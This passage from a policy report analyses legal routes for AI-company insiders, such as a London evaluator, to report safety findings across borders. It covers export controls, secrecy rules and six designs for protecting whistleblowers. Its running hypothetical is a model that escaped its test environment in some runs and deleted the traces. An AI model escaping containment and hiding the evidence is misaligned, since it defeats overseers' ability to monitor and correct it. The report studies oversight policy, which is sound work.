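Britain left the EU before the deadline for putting the Whistleblower Directive into national law, so the London evaluator would have to rely on British rules. English judges recognise a public-interest defence to a claim for breach of confidence, and they consider whether the recipient was suitable. But the Employment Rights Act does not protect a disclosure if the worker commits an offence by making it. One offence that might apply, created by the National Security Act 2023, is disclosing a trade secret without authority and with the intention of benefiting a foreign power. The maximum sentence is 14 years. It is unclear whether a court would apply this offence to a safety report, or whether an offence under American law would also remove the worker's protection.

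### Export controls that change within weeks

Sending an email can count as an export. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California can also count as one, known as a deemed export. Sending American technology on from London to Brussels is a re-export.

A January 2025 US rule required licences to export the weights of the most advanced AI models, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of the Commerce Department's export bureau then told officials not to enforce the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the department announced in May 2025 that it planned to rescind the rule, which left companies to judge the risk for themselves.

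On 12 June 2026 the department used a narrower method, a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included foreigners on Anthropic's staff. Officials feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

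The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). In July the head of the export bureau told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The June letter relied partly on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, Cyber Security News reported at the time, so the department could presumably impose similar controls on another developer.

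During those 18 days, a British evaluator at Anthropic could not lawfully have used the models without a licence, and sending any part of them to Brussels would have been even riskier. Because the order was a letter to one company, an insider might have learned of it only from the news. An insider's lawyer should therefore check the rules on the day the report goes out. A plain statement that a model had escaped its test environment is probably not controlled technology, since nobody could build or run the model from it. Weights, source code and detailed training methods are much more likely to need a licence.

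### Classified work

The law on classified information is stricter, because good motives may be no defence. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 covers government contractors as well as officials, and in R v Shayler (2002) the House of Lords held that a former intelligence officer could not use the public interest as a defence. An evaluator who tests a model with secret questions about chemical weapons, supplied by the government, might fall under the Act, while a colleague who runs ordinary coding tests would not. The EU's Whistleblower Directive leaves classified information to national law, so Article 21 does not solve this problem.

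In the United States, the government normally classifies only information that it owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, because the law treats it as secret whoever produces it. A model's answer to a test question about nuclear weapons design could therefore be a secret that the tester may not send to anyone who lacks clearance.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

The US government is now considering similar restrictions on AI companies' mathematics. Anthropic (2026) announced the findings behind this in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026)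 quotes the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

Describing a fault in a lifeboat hook doesn't make the hook more dangerous, but a full description of a cryptographic weakness gives an attacker most of what they need. Attackers could use it before organisations replace their cryptography, which can take years. The risk depends on what the weakness affects. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, and Anthropic published both.

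The current dispute is partly about who decides. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, says the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, is considering new rules. These might require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and would give the NSA a first look at significant findings. Reuters' sources say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the agency's request. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less sure that all three did.

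OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within national borders or a few laboratories.

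If the government also classified the findings, a researcher who told a European regulator about a weakness in European banks' systems could be committing a crime. Foreigners rarely qualify for American clearances, so many of the industry's foreign staff would lose access to the work. The companies' joint statement mentions reports to the American government and no other, although people worldwide presumably use the affected cryptography.

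### Security and misconduct

The case for limits is strongest where a report would spread the danger it describes. Every additional office that holds a file gives thieves another target. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' cryptography work. A safety regulator may have poor computer security, and it belongs to a government with its own industries and spies. Europeans would have the same worry if an employee of Mistral, a French developer, sent the company's model weights to Washington.

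But secrecy also helps a company that has something to hide. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first published in 2018), Katyal complains that courts too often stop defendants from seeing the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. Citing that article, Ganz and Koch write that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits uncover 16.5%. Fraud is not the same as a dangerous test result, but outsiders are in a similar position in both cases because the records belong to the company under suspicion.

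Governments also have reasons to hide information. VandeHei reports that the American administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after secret scrutiny. If a developer later sold one of those models in Europe, regulators there might never learn what the Americans had found. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a weakness that defenders want to fix may be useful to its own code-breakers. American rules forbid officials from classifying information to conceal a violation of law, but only people with access to the information can tell whether officials have broken that rule.

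LawAI suggested a government channel experienced in handling sensitive AI information, and considered the Commerce Department's export bureau a natural choice if the reporting rules then in force survived. The bureau later issued the order against Anthropic. It could probably keep technical secrets confidential, but an insider who wanted to report a mistake in such an order would need another channel.

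### What the London evaluator could send

Much of this conflict disappears if a report describes the problem without the means to exploit it. For example, the evaluator could tell the AI Office that the model left its sealed test environment in 6 of 200 runs in November (the figures are invented) and deleted the traces. The evaluator could add that the release team knows about the result and thinks the test was faulty, and give the name under which the developer stores the logs. The report should leave out the weights, the source code, the prompts that led to the escape and any software flaw the model used. If that flaw is in a widely used product, the product's maker needs the details first.

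The AI Office can then demand the logs from the developer under Article 91 of the AI Act. The developer would send them, and its own lawyers would check the export rules. This takes longer, and a narrow request could expose the evaluator. Even the short description carries some legal risk. A rival might pay to learn that an unreleased model has a serious fault, so a court could treat the test result as a trade secret.

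The evaluator could also help the AI Office check that the logs are genuine by including their hashes in the report. A hash is a short string computed from a file of any length, 64 characters long in one common version, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string. The AI Office can later use the hashes to test whether the developer has handed over the same files. Nobody can reconstruct a long log from its hash. A mismatch would not prove tampering, since the developer might have saved the log in another format.

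| Recipient | Does the US immunity apply? | Main remaining problem | What the evaluator could send |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Almost certainly not | An American lawsuit; British conditions on wider disclosures | The finding, the dates, the name of the test and the log's hash |
| California's Attorney General | Yes, for a suspected violation of law | No protection from dismissal under SB 53; no power over sales in the EU | The same, plus the log extracts needed to show the violation |
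| UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models | No | In 2025 it was not on Britain's list of official recipients | The finding first; any evidence only through a secure route that the institute arranges |
| A lawyer | Probably; the text names no country | The lawyer may need clearance or an export licence to see some material | A full account and the key documents, without weights, working exploits or classified material |

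The evaluator should normally talk to the lawyer first. British law protects a worker's disclosure to a lawyer for legal advice without the conditions it sets for reports to outsiders. The lawyer can then prepare a fuller report for California and a shorter one for Brussels. The immunity would not stop the developer from suing in England over the Californian report, but the evaluator could raise the public-interest defence in that case.

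### What a secure exchange would need

Port states avoid most of these difficulties because the data they share are harmless. An inspection record identifies the ship, lists its deficiencies and states whether inspectors detained it. Nobody can use that information to attack a ship, and the regional groups publish much of it. Political trouble can still interrupt the exchange, as with the suspended link between the Tokyo and Paris databases.

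AI authorities could routinely share a record of about the same length, naming the model and stating the type of failure, whether an official had confirmed it and what the developer did about it. If California's Attorney General received the evaluator's report and confirmed the escape, the AI Office could learn of it from such a record before the model went on sale. It could then ask the developer for the details without contacting the evaluator.

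Governments would need a formal agreement to share the underlying evidence. Article 78 of the AI Act already lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. Such an agreement should forbid the recipient from using the evidence for trade policy or espionage, or passing it on without the sender's consent. The governments would also have to settle export licences in advance, because a model may be only weeks from release.

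Officials could read sensitive logs in a secure room without taking copies. For a working exploit, the two authorities could run a test together and record only the result. They should store the insider's name separately from the technical file, so that engineers who check the evidence never learn who the insider is. If a company or an intelligence agency objects to sharing a finding, somebody independent, such as a judge with the necessary clearance, should be able to see it and decide whether to share it.

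An exchange between authorities would not protect an insider who writes directly to a foreign regulator. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity from criminal and civil liability for protected disclosures, but the authorities they list are American. Congress would have to add foreign regulators to the trade-secret immunity by name, and it could limit this to regulators that have signed an exchange agreement.

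## Six designs for cross-border protection compared

Under British law the London evaluator can already report to the EU's AI Office, but only on strict conditions. They also have no reliable claim against the Californian parent company, which controls their shares and may have ordered the dismissal. Six designs could close parts of this gap. Researchers have published treaty drafts that protect whistleblowers, and some have proposed an international body to receive reports. The other four designs, and the idea of modelling an AI treaty on the MLC, are this report's own, drawn from shipping practice and existing law.

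Six questions apply to all of them:

- **Does protection follow the person or the contract?** Many laws ask who pays the worker, not who controls the work.
- **Can someone outside the employer's home state impose a cost?** A port state can detain a ship, while an embedded evaluator such as METR can only publish.
- **Can an insider report without revealing who they are?** If only three people saw a test result, a secure inbox hides very little.
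- **Is there a remedy before the job ends?** The Maersk chief mate waited more than two years for OSHA's first order.
- **Does it cover contractors?** SB 53 does not.
- **Can it handle secrets?** The American trade-secret immunity almost certainly covers reports to American officials only.

### National law for staff abroad

Congress could apply the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to anyone, in any country, who works on a model that an American company controls. It would also have to make the parent company liable when its managers cause the retaliation, and protect reports made to foreign regulators. To cover contractors, it could adopt the definition that Gitau and colleagues propose, which is based on access to a non-public system rather than on who pays the worker. The Labor Department and the federal courts would enforce the law, as they already enforce the Seaman's Protection Act, which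 covers foreign seafarers on American-owned ships.

Some of Gitau and colleagues' other amendments would matter a lot to an insider working more than 5,000 miles from headquarters. If an employer acted against an insider within 90 days of a report, the law would presume retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. Officials could ask a court to keep the insider in their job while the case continued. The Labor Department could fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $100 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue.

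A developer could get round the presumption by waiting until day 91 to act. It could also leave the decision to managers in London who understood what executives in California wanted without being told in writing. The law would not cover developers that no American company controls, such as Mistral in France.

Employers would object that one dismissal in London could bring claims under two legal systems. Congress faced a similar objection in 1991, when it extended discrimination law to Americans working abroad. It excused employers from complying where doing so would break the law of the country where the person works. Courts could also deduct one award from the other. Persuading Congress to protect foreign citizens as well would probably be harder. The best argument may be self-interest, because a fault that a British evaluator finds in London could harm Americans as easily as one found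 by a colleague in San Francisco.

### A condition of selling the model

The EU could refuse to let a developer sell its most capable models unless the developer protected everyone with non-public access to them, wherever they worked and whoever paid them. It would amend the AI Act to set minimum terms, including a ban on using a contractor to remove someone who had made a report. Developers from outside the EU must already appoint a representative there, who could answer for breaches. The Commission would enforce the condition with fines, and would restrict sales only after repeated retaliation or retaliation that hid a serious risk.

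The maritime precedent is port state control, which also works without the flag state's consent.

A developer could avoid the condition most cheaply by keeping one new model out of the EU while still selling its old ones there. The condition should therefore cover the developer and everything it sells in the EU, so that retaliation over an unreleased model puts existing revenue at risk. The developer could still give a plausible reason for dismissing the insider. The AI Office's staff assess models rather than dismissals, so they might have to wait for an employment tribunal's ruling before they could fine anyone.

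Washington might well call this condition interference in American workplaces and respond with tariffs. But the United States has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, and a similar EU ban takes effect in December 2027. Both accept that market access can depend on how a foreign employer treats its workers. These bans are only a partial answer, since forced labour is a much graver abuse than the loss of a well-paid job. The EU has a better argument on safety grounds, because a regulator can't rely on a developer's test reports if the testers are afraid to correct them. It would also have to apply the condition to Mistral as strictly as to OpenAI.

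A fine would deter the developer, but the evaluator would not receive the money.

### Mutual recognition of reports

Under mutual recognition, each participating country would protect a report to another participant's AI authority as if the insider had made it at home. Much of the legal work is small:

1. A British minister could add the AI Office and California's Attorney General to the statutory list of recipients by order, without a new Act, though it would be unusual to list a foreign body.
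2. Ireland could protect reports to authorities outside the EU, because the Whistleblower Directive sets a minimum that member states may exceed.
3. California could add foreign regulators to SB 53 and section 1102.5.
4. Congress would have to widen the federal trade-secret immunity. Until it did, insiders would have to leave trade secrets out of their reports.

The courts where the insider works would enforce the protection. The maritime precedent is the onshore complaint, which seafarers can make under any flag.

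An employer could still argue that it objected to how the insider reported, as the bank did in the Kong case, or sue over trade secrets in a country outside the scheme. Mutual recognition also increases the number of authorities an insider can report to without strengthening the insider's rights. If Singapore joined without strengthening its own law, a tester there who has little protection for a report at home would have no more for a report to Brussels.

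Companies would object that insiders could pick whichever regulator was most easily alarmed, and that each new recipient could leak secrets. Letting insiders choose the regulator does little harm if a report only prompts a request for logs, which the developer can then explain. Leaks are a more serious problem, but the participants could reduce the danger by protecting only short reports that don't explain how to exploit the reported flaw.

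### A treaty modelled on the MLC

Draft AI treaties with whistleblower clauses already exist, but they borrow mainly from arms control and not from labour law. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban on AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Governments would establish "appropriate protections" for whistleblowers, but each state would decide nearly all of what those protections are. Miotti defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the state where the dangerous work takes place or to a trusted international agency. In the London case, the test took place in London and managers in California decided on the release, so a report to the EU's AI Office might not count as whistleblowing, even though the model will go on sale in the EU.

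*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more specific. MIRI is an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. Article X would protect employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and their families if they reported violations, or other activities that seriously risked human extinction, to any member government or to the treaty's technical body. Members would have to prevent dismissal, blacklisting, visa cancellation and prosecution, treat agreements to stay silent as void, and offer asylum. A government that allowed retaliation against a whistleblower would be in breach of the treaty, and the treaty's council could respond with extra monitoring or a call for sanctions.

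The draft also addresses work that crosses borders, giving the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. It makes each state responsible for stopping the part of any banned research that happens on its territory. MIRI says it added the whistleblower clause because the nuclear treaties have nothing similar. A person who informs international nuclear inspectors about their own government has only whatever protection that government's law provides.

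The London evaluator would benefit from Article X, but the treaty containing it would also prohibit training the model they were testing. Neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted anything close to such a ban. A treaty that covered only insider protection could keep most of Article X, drop the ban and take its structure from the MLC. One company, normally the developer, would be accountable to everyone who worked on its models, as a shipowner is to the crew. Home states would certify their developers' arrangements for protecting insiders, and a valid certificate would shorten checks in other countries.

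A "no more favourable treatment" clause would hold developers from non-member countries to the same standards as those from member countries. MIRI's draft is looser because members need not enforce the ban against non-members, though they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026).

Home states would do most of the enforcing, so a government could ratify the treaty, issue certificates and never investigate a dismissal. Some flag states have treated the MLC in much this way.

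A treaty would also be slow. The MLC took seven years to enter into force, and an AI treaty with a similar entry threshold, based on computing power instead of tonnage, might give the United States a veto. European maritime authorities signed the Paris MoU in 1982, before the MLC existed, and inspected ships under existing conventions. AI authorities could also start with a memorandum and negotiate the treaty later.

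### Binding company agreements

A parent company could sign a deed promising the same protection to everyone it gives non-public access to its models. The deed would let them sue in the country where they work and would require contractors to offer their staff the same terms. Since 1999, English law has let people enforce a contract they did not sign if the contract gives them that right.

The parent company can offer protections that a London tribunal would struggle to order. It controls the share plan, so it could agree to let shares keep vesting until a dispute ends. It could also give up its own trade-secret claims over protected reports, although it can't waive export controls or the rules on classified information.

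ITF agreements are the maritime precedent, because they bind the owner whatever flag the ship flies. The clothing industry has another in the Bangladesh Accord of 2013, in which brands agreed with global unions on factory safety and accepted binding arbitration. The unions took two brands to arbitration and settled both cases.

Few AI insiders have a union to represent them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests a possible substitute, for a hypothetical AI project under the US government. Technical staff who disagreed with a safety decision could have a surrogate argue their case, so the project's leaders need not know who raised it. The channel would have to resolve the disagreement, not just record it. In a company agreement, an outside lawyer could be the surrogate. The London evaluator has already argued with the release team, so a surrogate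 could no longer keep the evaluator anonymous, but one might have helped a week earlier.

A company could make the deed useless by excluding anyone who had "mishandled sensitive information", the reason OpenAI gave for its October dismissals. An independent arbitrator should therefore decide whether the exclusion applies, after reviewing how the company treated similar breaches by other staff.

One objection to the deed is that only careful companies will sign it. Governments and large customers could encourage others to sign by buying only from developers that had done so. Even a deed from one company would help its testers in Singapore, who may have no other protection.

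### An international office for insiders

An international office would receive reports, check them and pass its findings to an authority with power over the developer. It would also offer insiders a lawyer, emergency money or help to move abroad. The founding governments would have to fund the office, protect its files from searches and court orders, and promise visas. Beri and Baker suggest that an international whistleblower programme could deter countries from cheating on an AI agreement. Four of the 30 whistleblowers they studied received death threats, so some insiders might need to relocate.

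*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which examines how countries could check each other's compliance with a future agreement, contains the most detailed plan. Staff would regularly visit a building near their workplace that the inspecting side had secured. All visits would be equally long, so the employer couldn't tell which visitors had reported something. Visitors could read what their employer had declared about their own work and point out anything false. The two sides would agree in advance on what staff could reveal, such as a description of the violation but not the model's code. They could also agree on what officials were allowed to ask, so that the employer could find out from its staff if officials pressed them for secrets.

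Governments could set up a basic version quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes, with protections such as asylum guarantees, as highly feasible within a year.

A violator could defeat the office by confining the secret to a small, loyal group. Published credits name 85 core contributors to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 712 to Google's Gemini. Suppose that everyone who knows about a violation has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If n people know, the chance of at least one report is

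1 − 0.95ⁿ

The formula gives about a 99% chance that at least one of 85 people reports, but only 14% for the three who saw a single test result. Colleagues influence each other, so a large group could stay silent more often than the formula implies. Still, the office would probably be much better at discovering a secret training project than a suppressed test result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that fewer people may know as AI systems take over engineering work.

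Like an ITF inspector, the office could take up a case but not stop a release. It would have to persuade the AI Office or another authority to act, and to act quickly if the release was a few weeks away. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system for urgent intelligence that cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in the system's first year.

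Governments might regard the office as a foreign spy service. MIRI's draft concedes that rewards could look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". The office could avoid some of this suspicion by covering legal and living costs and leaving rewards to national law, as with the American pollution awards. This would also be much cheaper. Helping 40 insiders a year at $150,000 each would cost $6 million, while replacing $2.5 million of lost shares for each would cost $100 million.

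The office would also need independence from the most powerful governments. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body must protect whistleblowers' identities, but it must also give the US and Chinese governments all the information it receives, unfiltered. An engineer who reported a secret government project in either country could therefore be sending the details to the government that ran it, and those details might reveal who wrote the report. The draft also requires the council's consensus for an inspection, so a single member could block one. Insiders would be safer under *Article X*, a version of the clause on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It. That version sends reports to an international agency, lets a majority approve inspections and does not require everything to be shared with the two governments.

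### The designs side by side

The first table assumes that each design includes the terms described above.

| Design | Follows the person or the contract? | Cost from outside the home state? | Can the source stay hidden? | Remedy before the job ends? | Contractors? | Secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National law for staff abroad | Person | No | No new help | Yes, by court order | Yes | Only if Congress widens the immunity |
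| Condition of selling | Person | Yes, fines and limits on sales | Partly, through the AI Office's inbox | A deterrent only | Yes | Partly; American law still applies |
| Mutual recognition | Depends on local law | Yes, through the authority that receives the report | Partly | Whatever local law offers | Depends on local law | Yes, for short reports |
| Treaty on the MLC model | Person | Yes, in member markets | Partly | Depends on national law | Yes | Yes, if members agree on rules |
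| Company agreement | Person | Yes, through a local court or arbitrator | Yes, if a surrogate acts early | Yes, shares keep vesting | Yes | The company's own secrets only |
| International office | Person | Only through other authorities | Yes, if many people visit | Money and a lawyer, but not the job | Yes | Yes, within agreed limits |

In the London case, the designs differ most in whom the evaluator could turn to after losing the work.

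| Design | Evaluator on the UK subsidiary's payroll | Evaluator whom a contractor in a fourth country supplies |
|---|---|---|
| National law for staff abroad | Could claim against the Californian parent | The same, but must show that the developer asked for a replacement |
| Condition of selling | The Commission could fine the developer; the evaluator would still rely on a British claim | The same, if the terms treat a lapsed assignment as retaliation |
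| Mutual recognition | A report to the AI Office would no longer need to meet the stricter British conditions | Probably the same, because the work is in London |
| Treaty on the MLC model | Britain would have to provide a remedy, and the EU could act against the model | The same; the contractor's country would also have to ban blacklists, if it joined |
| Company agreement | Could sue the parent in London and keep vesting shares | Could sue the developer directly, but may have no shares to protect |
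| International office | A lawyer, money and perhaps a new visa | The same, and probably worth more to someone with less money |

The contractor variant is hardest to prove under the American law, because the evidence that the developer requested a replacement may be held by a contractor in a country where American courts have little power. A presumption of retaliation within 90 days of a report would help only if it also applied to lapsed assignments.

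### Combinations that could start small

The condition of selling and the company agreement would complement each other if the EU accepted a signed deed as proof that a developer met the condition. The agreement would give the evaluator their own claim against the parent, and the condition would expose the developer to a fine if it ignored the deed. The AI Office could try this first in the code of practice, which already contains a promise not to retaliate. But the code is voluntary, so a developer that disliked the new terms could withdraw.

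Mutual recognition needs only two or three jurisdictions to be useful. In the London case, Britain, the EU and California would cover the workplace, the market and the head office respectively. California can't conclude a treaty, but its Attorney General could probably sign a non-binding memorandum like the Paris MoU. The main threat is that federal law could pre-empt the Californian rules whose breach an insider would report.

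If all three of these designs were in force, the evaluator would first see a lawyer, then send the AI Office a short report. British law would treat the AI Office as a listed recipient. If the subsidiary dismissed the evaluator, they could ask a tribunal to continue their pay, and their shares would keep vesting under the deed. The AI Office could demand the logs and ask the developer to explain the dismissal. The release team would still know who had found the escape, and the evaluator might still have to leave Britain when their visa ran out. An international office that could offer visas would help with the visa problem, and two or three governments could found one.

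Congress could extend American law abroad on its own, but it has not yet passed even a domestic version of the protections. A treaty can come later, after a few countries have tried its terms.

### The Paris Call, the Manchester Compact and the US-China dialogue

Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The governments are France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories accept that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact" (Dutch government, 2026, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*). The French group CeSIA has criticised the Call, saying it lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI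 firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

The Call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but it sets no deadlines. Its signatories could still build on it. The companies could sign a common deed, and a few of the governments could fund an office and offer visas. However, the United States, home to most frontier developers, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, two of the largest employers of AI researchers.

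Britain hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a broader "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how they managed those risks. The announcement does not mention insiders, which leaves a gap because developers may hide incidents and experts can't ask for the results of tests they don't know about. It would help if each government also committed to protecting people who tell any participating authority that a developer's report is false. This commitment would fit naturally in the proposed standards that the UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

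Protection for insiders can start without the United States and China, and a G20 text that both governments accept might be weaker than one that Britain and the EU could agree on alone. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both countries on board, which is surely right for an agreement on how to control the most powerful models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. In the meantime, ministers could add the AI Office to Britain's list of recipients, since this needs only an order.

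In September 2026 the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel resembles the hotline between leaders in Miotti's treaty, but Miotti put whistleblower protection in the same article, and neither government has announced any such protection. The channel could also endanger insiders. If American officials asked Beijing about an incident that only a few engineers at a Chinese developer knew of, the Chinese authorities would have a short list of suspects. A Chinese question to Washington could expose an American in the same way. The two governments could agree not to use such questions to search for the source. Compliance would be difficult to verify, but neither government would have to reveal any secrets.
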